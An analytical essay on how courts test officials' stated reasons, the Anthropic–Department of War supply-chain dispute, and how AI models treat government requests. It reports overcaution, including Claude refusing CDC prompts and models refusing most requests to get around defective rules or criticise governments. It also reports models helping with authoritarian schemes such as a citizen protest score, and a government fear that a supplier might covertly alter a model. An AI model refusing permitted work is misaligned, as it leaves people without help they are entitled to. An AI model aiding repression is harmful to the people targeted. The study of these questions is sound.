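In 2017 President Donald Trump restricted entry to the United States from eight countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. As a candidate he had called for a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslim immigration, so the challengers said the stated reason, poor security checks on travellers, was a pretext. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld the restrictions by five votes to four. It assumed it could look beyond their text, but asked only whether they were plausibly related to the government's security aim. The restrictions were based on a review of many countries by several agencies, did not mention religion, and covered about 8 percent of the world's Muslims.

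Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought a reasonable observer would conclude that hostility to Muslims had motivated the policy. She noted that the government had refused to disclose the report of its review, and she compared the decision to *Korematsu*. The majority rejected that comparison but said *Korematsu* had been gravely wrong on the day it was decided.

A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's claim that the Justice Department needed a citizenship question on the census to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that his staff had looked for a department willing to request the question. They tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office before the Civil Rights Division agreed. The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways the Census Bureau could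 supply the data.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both opinions. In the census case, he said that courts should not reject an official's stated reason simply because the official also had others. He rejected the reason given in this case because the documents did not support it at all. Justice Clarence Thomas warned in dissent that political opponents can always accuse an administration of bad faith, so the ruling could invite endless lawsuits.

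The challengers in the census case had thousands of pages of internal documents, while those in the travel ban case had mostly public remarks. The Court also asked a different question in each case, and an official is much more likely to win on one than on the other.

| Question for the reviewer | Effect |
|---|---|
| Could the stated reason justify the act? | The official nearly always wins |
| Was it the real reason? | Depends on what the documents show |
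| Would the official have done the same without the improper motive? | The official can win despite a bad motive |

The Court asked the first question in the travel ban case and the second in the census case. Courts often ask the third in cases about retaliation for speech, and it resembles the predominant-purpose test under Article 18 of the European Convention.

Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes a way to reconcile the two rulings. Courts should defer to genuine operational judgments, such as whether a tool is safe to use in a military system. When officials use a security power to punish someone, courts should ask whether the punishment fits the risk the power was meant to address and whether the record supports the stated reason. Otherwise officials could win deference in any political dispute by calling it a matter of national security. The proposal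 is sensible, but an exclusion from government contracts can be both a security measure and a punishment, so judges would still have to decide which it mainly is.

### Troops in Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

In 2025 President Trump took control of National Guard troops, who normally answer to state governors, and sent them to cities where people were protesting against immigration raids. He relied mainly on a statute that lets a president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The states sued, and judges had to decide how much to believe the president's account of what was happening in those cities.

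In June a federal appeals court allowed the deployment in Los Angeles to continue. The judges held that they could review the president's decision but should accept it if it reflected a plausible assessment of the facts within a range of honest judgment. The decision met this test because there was evidence that protesters had thrown dangerous objects at officers and damaged vehicles.

That October, Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, found that he had failed this test in Portland. Recent protests there had been small and mostly calm, she found, and the president's claims were "simply untethered to the facts". An appeals panel disagreed, two to one, relying partly on the government's statement that it had moved 115 federal protective officers to Portland. Government lawyers then admitted that the figure was wrong. The appeals court set aside the panel's ruling so that more of its judges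 could reconsider the case, and Immergut permanently blocked the deployment after a trial.

In Chicago, Judge April Perry found the government's declarations unreliable because officials had cited arrests as evidence of violent protest without mentioning that grand juries had refused to indict some of the people arrested. In *Trump v. Illinois* (December 2025), the Supreme Court left her order against the deployment in place without needing to decide whether to believe the president's account of the protests. It interpreted the statute itself and concluded that "regular forces" probably meant the regular military. On that reading, the president could use the statute only where he could lawfully have used soldiers to enforce the law, and he had not shown that he could do so in Illinois.

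Other judges were also losing confidence in official statements. By October 2025, a team led by the law professor Ryan Goodman had found more than 35 lawsuits against the second Trump administration in which judges expressed distrust of the government's information or assurances. The team counted judges' reactions, not proven lies, and only in cases that somebody thought worth bringing, so the count isn't enough to determine what share of official statements were false or whether earlier administrations did better. Still, a judge who learns that a department has submitted false declarations has good reason to check its next ones.

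Judges still trust the government in some cases. In 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a federal employees' union that an executive order was retaliatory. A fact sheet issued with the order contained hostile remarks about unions, but the court thought the president would have issued the order anyway for legitimate security reasons.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Two courts reached opposite conclusions on closely related facts in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic had supplied Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies since 2024, on terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

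On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use a different law to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company. The formal papers followed on 3 March.

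These cases concern a supplier's contract terms, not an AI model's refusal to follow an order. Anthropic could not technically enforce the restrictions or see how the department used Claude. The court records include one episode of refusal, in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Department of War later cited the episode as a reason for distrust, although nothing suggested that the company had caused it deliberately.

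The department sent two designation letters under different statutes, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic challenged one in San Francisco. The challenge to the other had to go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because the 2018 law behind that letter requires it, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

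### San Francisco looks behind the reason

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she also asked whether Anthropic's public criticism of the government was a substantial motive for the government's measures against the company. Once Anthropic had shown that it was, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the criticism, not merely that it could have.

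Lin based her answer largely on dates. While the disputed restrictions were in force, the department had given Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a top secret clearance. The department's records contained no concern about a supply chain risk before Hegseth announced one, and a four-page memo setting out the risk appeared on the next working day. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the memo, although the department's regulations required the assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence.

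The government's explanation then changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. In a second declaration a week later, Michael discussed only the risk that the company might tamper with future versions.

Officials had also behaved as if they did not believe the threat was real. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying a product he was about to call dangerous. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote in an email to the company about a new contract, "I think we are very close here". The government later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work. Lin concluded that the security rationale appeared to be a pretext and that the real aim was to make a public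 example of a critic.

The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for its speech. Lin thought officials could have been punishing the company in public while hoping to make a deal in private. The government also said that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. That is plausible for the decision to stop buying Claude, which Lin said the department was free to make. It is much less plausible for an order to every federal agency, including those with no military role, or for a ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company. The government conceded that no statute authorised that ban.

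Lin also found that the department should have warned Anthropic and let it respond first. The main concern in the memo rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works, which the company could easily have corrected. Nobody had shown that the matter was too urgent for the department to write to the company first.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government, agreed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Military planners do need to know what their tools will do. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why the government went so much further.

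### Washington leaves the risk to the Secretary

The D.C. Circuit had been more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtained vital technology during an active military conflict.

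The judges heard oral argument in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the angry rhetoric and the supposed off switch, because the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust, and that Anthropic might draw new red lines. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that distrusted the company could simply stop doing business with it. Judge Karen Henderson called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

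On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk. The majority also concluded that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility and that he had not exceeded his powers under the statute or the Constitution.

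| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, from the defence act for 2011 | Section 4713, from a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main question | Did officials act for the reason they gave? | Could the department find a security risk? |
| Result | Unlawful retaliation, and no valid finding of risk | Lawful use of the Secretary's authority |

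The different statutes explain part of the disagreement. Lin read "adversary" and "sabotage" to mean hostile, covert acts, and thought that a company openly insisting on contract terms did not fit that description. The Washington judges had to apply a broader definition, which covers "any person", whether or not they are an enemy. Even so, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises them for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a narrower kind of threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, complains that contractors can no longer tell what might count as a supply chain risk.

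But the courts disagreed about retaliation because they disagreed about why officials had acted. The wording of the statutes cannot explain this, since Anthropic brought the retaliation claim under the First Amendment in both courts. On the day of the Washington ruling, Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributed the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms rather than to its speech. If that is right, the department would have made the designation even if Amodei had said nothing in public.

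Katsas's point about unpredictability is true but doesn't explain why the department singled out Anthropic. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its better argument was that a company with strong moral views might secretly train a future model to act on them. A government could reasonably worry about that, and a supplier with published red lines may be more likely to do it than one without. But the department tests each version before using it and had no evidence that Anthropic had planned to do this. On this record, Lin's account of the motive is more persuasive, but the Washington majority had a good case for letting the department judge the technical risk.

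The exclusion continued after the San Francisco ruling. In early September Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 act was still in force, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it three weeks later.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objects that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted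 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

### Checking the ministry's stated purpose

Suppose once more that the interior ministry wants an AI agent to identify everyone at the banned demonstration, and says it is looking for arsonists. The agent can defer to the ministry on how dangerous the arsonists are and whether they are likely to strike again. It has no comparable reason to defer on whether that is why the ministry wants the list, since a dishonest official would give the same explanation.

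An agent can fairly easily look for the kind of evidence that mattered in the census and Anthropic cases, without guessing what the minister privately thinks. It can check whether the ministry ordered the search before anyone had reported a fire, whether the ministry's explanation changes when the agent asks a question, and whether the search goes well beyond what that explanation requires.

Suppose, as before, that one such request in ten is illegitimate, and that the agent finds three warning signs, one after another. The ratios are invented for illustration.

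| What the agent learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability of illegitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 10% |
| The ministry ordered the search before any report of a fire | 3 | 25% |
| Its explanation changed when the agent asked about this | 4 | 57% |
| It rejected a search limited to phones near the fires | 4 | 84% |

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent. An honest but disorganised official might muddle the dates, correct the explanation and insist on the original search because a superior wants it done that day. If the three signs together had a ratio of 8 instead of 48, the probability would be 47 percent. An agent with a 75 percent threshold for refusing would then comply, while one with a 10 percent threshold would still refuse.

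The agent should give hostile language less weight than a mismatch between the stated reason and the request. Politicians often insult demonstrators, and the police may still have a real fire to investigate. In the travel ban and union cases, hostile remarks did not defeat measures that the judges thought had an independent justification. The agent should take such remarks more seriously when the request targets the people the minister has attacked and the stated purpose does not explain why.

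A sign of pretext is also a reason to ask for better evidence before refusing outright. The agent could stop relying on the official's word and ask for a fire report, a case number it can look up, or confirmation from someone outside the ministry. If the ministry says its intelligence is secret, the agent can still ask when the investigation began and who approved it. An official who has misled the agent about one search should face closer checks on the next.

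An AI agent sometimes sees evidence that a court doesn't. The justices who decided *Korematsu* never saw the reports that contradicted DeWitt, but Ennis and Burling did, because they worked inside the government. An agent that helps a ministry draft its legal papers may be in the same position. If the ministry asks it to tell a judge that demonstrators started the fires, and the file contains a fire brigade report that attributes them to faulty wiring, the agent should point out the contradiction and decline to write the false statement. It doesn't need to determine the minister's motives to do so. The ministry could prevent this by keeping the report out of the file, so when the ministry chose the file's contents, the absence of contradictory evidence is only weak evidence of good faith.

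## How AI systems now treat official requests

The interior ministry's agent would probably run on a commercial AI model, whose developer has decided roughly how far the model should trust its users. OpenAI and Anthropic publish these decisions. Neither company gives a numerical threshold for refusal, but their rules imply different presumptions about officials. Researchers have also begun to measure how models respond when someone asks for help gaining or resisting power.

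### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. It released the newest version on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out while staying faithful to human oversight.

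In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the previous version and found that the absolute limits were unchanged and the "chain of command" was essentially the same. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by source. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by its other instructions, then the product developer's, then the user's.

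Public office does not affect this ranking. A minister who types a request is a user like anyone else. A ministry that builds its own tool counts as the developer, so its instructions override those of the officials who use the tool. It could, for example, require a case number for every phone search. If an official attaches the emergency decree as a file, the model should treat the decree as information. It can then give the decree something like *Skidmore* weight, considering what it says without having to obey it.

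Under the 2025 version, the model should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and it should never refuse unless the chain of command requires it. This amounts to a presumption of regularity for private citizens as well as officials.

A few subjects get the opposite treatment. OpenAI commits never to let its models facilitate persecution or mass surveillance in any deployment. So if the model classifies identifying 20,000 demonstrators as mass surveillance, the ministry's reasons are irrelevant, but if it classifies the request as ordinary data matching on records the ministry already holds, it should presume that the ministry means well.

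The 2025 version also has a rule like the necessity step of proportionality. The model should keep its actions narrowly tailored and proportionate to the user's objective, and prefer methods that are easy to reverse and disturb other people as little as possible. If the objective is to catch arsonists, exposing thousands of other people looks like a side effect the model should try to avoid. But Mowshowitz points out that users can now override this rule, which used to be fixed. An official could therefore tell the model to stop looking for a milder option, although the limits on surveillance would still apply.

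OpenAI lets a model decline a request but not take further action to stop it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in September 2025 the company added a section to its Model Spec that bars models from pursuing goals of their own. Under that section, a model must not act as an enforcer of laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue by themselves. The newest version of the Model Spec encourages a model to voice disagreement, so the ministry's agent could object openly, but it could not send the request to a newspaper or a judge.

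OpenAI itself may refer a case to law enforcement after human review if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, but this offers little protection against a ministry that runs the police.

### What OpenAI leaves to governments

In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its work with national security and law enforcement agencies. It argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not unaccountable regimes or a few private companies. Protecting the public can require force and intrusions on privacy, and OpenAI thinks governments should decide when to use them, as long as those governments answer to their publics and act within the rule of law.

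OpenAI's presumption of legitimacy is strong, but it depends on the system of government rather than the particular request. When OpenAI chooses partners, it intends to consider their democratic institutions, respect for rights and oversight. It expects to work with the United States and its allies, though an alliance alone is not enough, and it may suspend a partner that persistently departs from the principles. Like the European margin of appreciation, this approach could be slow to respond when a trusted democracy starts to decline. OpenAI would also have to judge its home government, which can regulate it and is a potential customer.

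The principles exclude three kinds of use, whoever the partner is:

- mass domestic surveillance
- high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, without appropriate human judgment and accountability
- evading legal obligations, oversight or accountability

They do not rule out intelligence work, criminal investigations or offensive military operations as such.

OpenAI's definition of mass domestic surveillance includes "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring and retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights. The ministry could reply that the decree authorises its search, and that nobody has a legal right to attend a banned demonstration. A government that writes the law can often satisfy such tests formally. "Unconstrained" is the more useful word, because a reviewer can ask what limits the ministry has placed on the search and the use of the names.

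The second exclusion would require a human, not the agent alone, to decide which demonstrators meet the legal standard for arrest. This protects people from a careless ministry but does much less to protect them from a dishonest one, whose officials would willingly sign the warrants themselves.

OpenAI expects its decisions about particular partnerships to build up into a kind of case law. It promises to share these precedents within the company but does not promise to publish them. Unless it does, outsiders cannot criticise a bad decision the way lawyers can criticise a bad judgment. However, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* describes a programme the company launched in August 2026 to give oversight bodies expertise and tools for examining how governments use AI. The programme is a sensible addition to these principles, because whether governments can be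 presumed accountable depends on how well oversight bodies do their job.

### Anthropic's rule on illegitimate power

Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts less weight on who is asking. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution's instruction that Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways". Anthropic compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, or an employee refusing to break antitrust law, and applies the instruction even to its own requests.

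Under this approach, a model does not automatically trust a ministry or other public body, since it must be ready to refuse even its own developer. The test is also broader than legality, so a request for help packing the constitutional court could fail it even if the statute were valid.

The instruction specifies what Claude should refuse but not how sure Claude must be before refusing. The soldier can see that the protesters are peaceful, while an agent that receives the ministry's request sees only a decree and a table of phone numbers. If the comparison with the soldier sets the standard, Claude should refuse only when the abuse is plain. If a serious possibility of illegitimacy is enough, Claude should refuse on much weaker evidence. Two models could therefore follow the same instruction and treat the ministry very differently.

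The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Anthropic told *Time* magazine that models it supplies to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same text. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that Claude's right to refuse therefore disappears where it matters most. The criticism is fair, although a specialised model might still follow similar unpublished rules.

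The essay adds that Anthropic had already shown it could ask the public about such values. In 2023 the company helped run an experiment in which a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for an AI constitution. Their version overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Those differences do not show how far the participants wanted a model to trust officials, but a similar experiment could include that question.

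### Helping people take power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026) is a set of test requests that measures how often models help someone gain power or reduce somebody else's. It was used to test 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. In 576 of the requests, an ordinary user describes a situation and asks for help. A third of these users want to gain power without anyone losing any, a third want to reduce someone else's power without gaining any, and a third want to take power from someone else. Another 192 control requests shift no power but touch on other subjects that models tend to decline.

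| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| Reduce someone else's power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused the three kinds of power request in the same order. They also refused more often when more people stood to lose, from 13.8 percent of power grabs against an individual to 41.3 percent of those against a whole society.

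Much of this reflects general caution. Models that often refused one type of request also tended to refuse the others, including the controls. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 percent for the most compliant model to 35.2 percent for the most cautious. A model's refusal of a power grab is therefore at least as informative about the model as about the request. But general caution can't explain everything, because refusals of the control requests did not rise with the number of people affected.

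The odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) for power requests that concerned government were 2.66 times the average across settings. Control requests showed nearly the same pattern, though it was too uncertain to rule out chance. Models may be more likely to refuse requests about government in general, whether or not anyone is seeking power.

Martorell and colleagues found no sign that models defer to people who already hold power. When all three kinds of power request were combined, the odds of refusal rose by about a third with each step from newcomer to established to dominant user. The effect was not clear within any single kind, but it is the opposite of what a presumption in favour of officials would produce. Models also refused more often when the user was another AI agent, which may matter to a ministry that sends its requests through one.

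The models were slightly less willing to help Americans take power from people in other countries than to help people in other countries take power from Americans. The researchers grouped countries by their alignment with the United States or China, so the result does not show whether models are more willing to help a government when its courts are independent.

These figures are not error rates. The researchers deliberately left out how the user planned to gain power, so that a model could not object to the method. But whether power is legitimate depends largely on how someone gets it. A colonel who wants to lead the country can stand for election or stage a coup, and a model given only the ambition cannot tell which the colonel intends. Some of the refusals, which made up 23.6 percent of responses, were surely unnecessary, and many of the other responses were harmless.

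An automated judge also counted partial help as compliance, so offering the ministry a narrower search would score the same as handing over every name. The researchers sent single messages with the models' reasoning switched off. An agent that can think, ask questions and look up a warrant may behave quite differently.

### Openly authoritarian requests

Models are more likely to refuse when the request itself reveals an improper aim. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods, such as building a system of mass surveillance or spreading disinformation. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and Hall counted scores of 4 or higher as resistance. When Hall made the requests directly, resistance varied greatly between developers' models.

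| Model | Direct requests resisted |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All |
| GPT-5.4 | All |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most |
| Grok 4 | About half |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Slightly over a fifth |

In one scenario, which is close to the ministry's request, Hall asked for a system that would disrupt protests and use facial recognition to identify the organisers. GPT-5.4 declined, citing surveillance, repression and targeted abuse. By contrast, Grok helped design a court reform that would end judicial independence while looking like modernisation, and DeepSeek produced a "Civic Responsibility Score" that penalised citizens for joining unauthorised protests.

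These results are compatible with the much lower refusal rates in *PowerBench*, where most requests contain nothing as plainly wrong as a plan to persecute opponents. Together, the two tests suggest that some models reliably refuse to help with obvious abuse but mostly comply when the abuse is less obvious. This behavior resembles Thayer's clear-mistake rule, whether or not the developers intended it.

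Hall found that models resisted less when the purpose of a request was less visible. Officials rarely announce that they want to persecute anyone, so the results for direct requests probably overstate how much models would resist in practice. Hall thinks models need to better understand the larger project they are contributing to, but points out that this is hard. An official might ask for help to "optimize citizen engagement scoring", which could be ordinary public administration or part of a system of repression, depending on facts the model does not have.

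An official may be able to switch to another developer's more compliant model, which limits what any one company's rules can achieve. However, the results apply only to the model versions tested, and developers often change their models. Hall had also not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgments.

### Refusals that help the authorities

A cautious model can also give officials too much deference by refusing to help the people they govern. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied requests for help breaking rules that do not deserve obedience. An AI model wrote 1,290 cases covering 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords, and the researchers checked them with automated tests and human review. In some cases the authority had seized power illegitimately or exceeded its jurisdiction. In others the rule was unfair or unfairly applied, or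 the user had a good reason for an exception. The set also included sound rules for comparison.

The researchers tested 18 versions of models from seven families. The models declined 75.4 percent of the requests to get around defective rules, even when helping posed no separate danger. They engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5 percent of cases, which means many of the refusals cannot have come from a failure to detect the problem. In one case, two models gave opposite responses to the same request for help from a journalist living under authoritarian censorship.

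The 75.4 percent figure probably overstates the error. The researchers wrote each story so that a careful reader could tell the rule was defective, and rejected cases that a reasonable person might dispute. Outside a test, a model has only the user's side of the story, and someone who wants to break a good rule has an incentive to describe it as unjust. Every user in the cases also asks how to evade the rule, and none asks for help with a lawful remedy, such as writing a complaint. Only about a fifth of the cases concern rules made by governments.

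An AI usually needs less trust in a user to help them criticise a government than to help them break a rule. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write flyers and poems attacking governments and leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict free speech, compared with 14 percent for countries that protect it.

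The Board sent its requests from Australia, mostly to computers in the United States, so the restrictive countries' laws did not apply. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still refused to write a protest flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Other models refused, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of why it refused.

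A model that applies Thai law to a user in Australia gives the Thai government a power over foreigners that Thai courts do not have. Even the European margin of appreciation does not extend this far, since in *Handyside* it let Britain restrict a book only within Britain.

The Board could not determine the cause. Models might learn the pattern from their training data or from attempts to make them safer. When the Board asked for opinions instead of flyers, models that advised against protesting in restrictive countries often mentioned the danger to the protester. That advice is reasonable for someone in Bangkok, but the danger is a poor reason to refuse a request from someone in Sydney. The Board used few prompts, so a larger test may find a different gap.

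Some refusals closely follow a government's priorities. China requires AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in the country concerned. Models developed in China were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about another country, real or invented.

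These models were more sensitive to whether a request would help people organise than to whether it criticised the government, and they often declined to help with peaceful pro-government rallies. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors care most about collective action. The models also refused some requests for criticism that had little potential to bring people together, even though they could distinguish it from organising.

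Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused these refusals, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and design. Comparisons of overall refusal rates depended heavily on which models they included. The comparison between countries is stronger evidence because only the place changed. It shows that a model can refuse many requests without acting as a check on the state. For example, it might refuse to help citizens organise a march but still help a ministry identify everyone who attended.

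### Blocked work at the Centers for Disease Control

In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the clearest known case of a model obstructing real official work. A refusal like this need not involve any suspicion of the official. Disease agencies ask about dangerous pathogens as part of their work, and developers make models especially cautious on that subject because the same information could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI's 2025 Spec forbids detailed instructions for making biological weapons whatever the context. Such a rule will sometimes stop a scientist with a good reason to ask. Making the model trust officials more would not help, because the rule applies however honest the model thinks they are.

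The agency noticed the refusals, knew whom to contact and got them fixed. People harmed by wrongful compliance are much less able to complain to the developer. The demonstrators, for example, would probably never learn that an agent had put their names on a list. A company that adjusts its models in response to complaints will therefore hear far more about wrongful refusals than about wrongful compliance, and its models may gradually become more deferential to officials without anyone deciding that they should.

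### Testing for legitimacy

None of these studies measures how often models wrongly refuse or wrongly obey real officials. Most of the requests come from private citizens, and a model cannot check the identity of anyone who claims to hold office. The studies also use different standards to assess the requests.

| Study | Typical request | Standard for judging it |
|---|---|---|
| Martorell and colleagues | Help me gain power | Whether power shifts, and from whom |
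| Hall | Help me build a tool of repression | Resemblance to historical authoritarian methods |
| Pattison and colleagues | Help me get round this rule | Whether a reasonable person would see the defect |
| Oversight Board | Help me criticise this government | An outside rating of the country's freedom |
| Liu and colleagues | Help me take part in politics | None, since only the differences matter |

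A refusal rate means little without an agreed standard for which requests are legitimate. Suppose half the requests in a test are illegitimate. One model refuses 40 percent of both kinds, while another refuses 70 percent of the illegitimate requests and 10 percent of the legitimate ones. Both refuse 40 percent overall, but the first model's refusals give no indication of whether a request is legitimate, while the second model is seven times as likely to refuse an illegitimate request as a legitimate one.

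Researchers could get closer to an answer by changing one fact at a time, as Liu and colleagues did with countries. They could give an agent the ministry's request with a warrant that it can find in a court register, then with one that it can't. They could also vary whether the fire broke out before or after the ministry ordered the search. An agent that refuses equally often in every version is reacting to the subject. One that refuses more often when the warrant is missing is at least responding to evidence of legitimacy. Lawyers from the country concerned could judge each version beforehand, and the researchers could report the cases on which the lawyers disagree.

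Outside researchers would still be testing public models. Hall warns that such tests cannot show what someone inside a government or an AI company could do with special access, and Anthropic's specialised models may follow different rules. Legislators, auditors or courts with access to a ministry's own system could run the paired requests on it. They could also read the log of its officials' actual requests, which no outside test can reproduce.

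## How strong should the presumption be?

An auditor who runs paired requests on a ministry's system must first decide which ones the agent should refuse. People would agree about most requests but disagree about the rest. Some think an AI should do whatever a lawful authority asks, because nobody elected the company that built it. Others want it to obey officials only within the law. Still others want it to refuse some legal requests too, because a government can use legal powers to escape control.

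| Request | Defer to lawful authority | Defer within the law | Test legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match phones at a burned warehouse, with a valid warrant | Comply | Comply | Comply |
| Name every demonstrator, under a decree that courts would read more narrowly than the ministry does | Comply | Refuse | Refuse |
| Name every demonstrator, under a new statute that clearly allows it | Comply | Comply | Probably refuse |
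| Help a mayor evacuate a town before the council can hold the vote the law requires | Unclear | Probably refuse | Comply |

### Leaving it to lawful authority

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has argued bluntly for deference. In January 2026 he told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny. Tech Policy Press quotes him as saying, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Compact reports that when he banned Anthropic's products, he argued that the president and the American people should decide how the military behaves, rather than "unelected tech executives". He was objecting to a company's contract terms, but the argument applies equally to refusals that a company trains into a model.

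Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (not the Thayer of the clear-mistake rule) makes the argument more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but says it cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". His institute, which filed the only brief on the government's side, told the D.C. Circuit that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. The docket lists briefs for Anthropic from 149 former judges and from a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

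The argument for deferring to officials is strongest where the government depends on the model. If an interior ministry has dismissed its analysts, the model's refusal can stop a policy altogether. Voters can remove the minister responsible for that policy, but they have no such control over the model's developer.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, thinks the department had a legitimate fear that built-in restrictions might block necessary work. It calls technology a crude instrument for controlling moral behaviour because such restrictions miss the context of a request. But it also considers Anthropic's refusal justifiable, arguing that people who use AI under loose rules tend to stop questioning it. It points to police departments that arrested the wrong people after relying too heavily on facial recognition.

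The main difficulty with "any lawful use" is that somebody has to decide what is lawful. If the department decides alone, the phrase means any use that its own lawyers approve. Thayer expects judges to keep reviewing such decisions, but judges can review only what somebody challenges, and few people challenge surveillance they don't know about.

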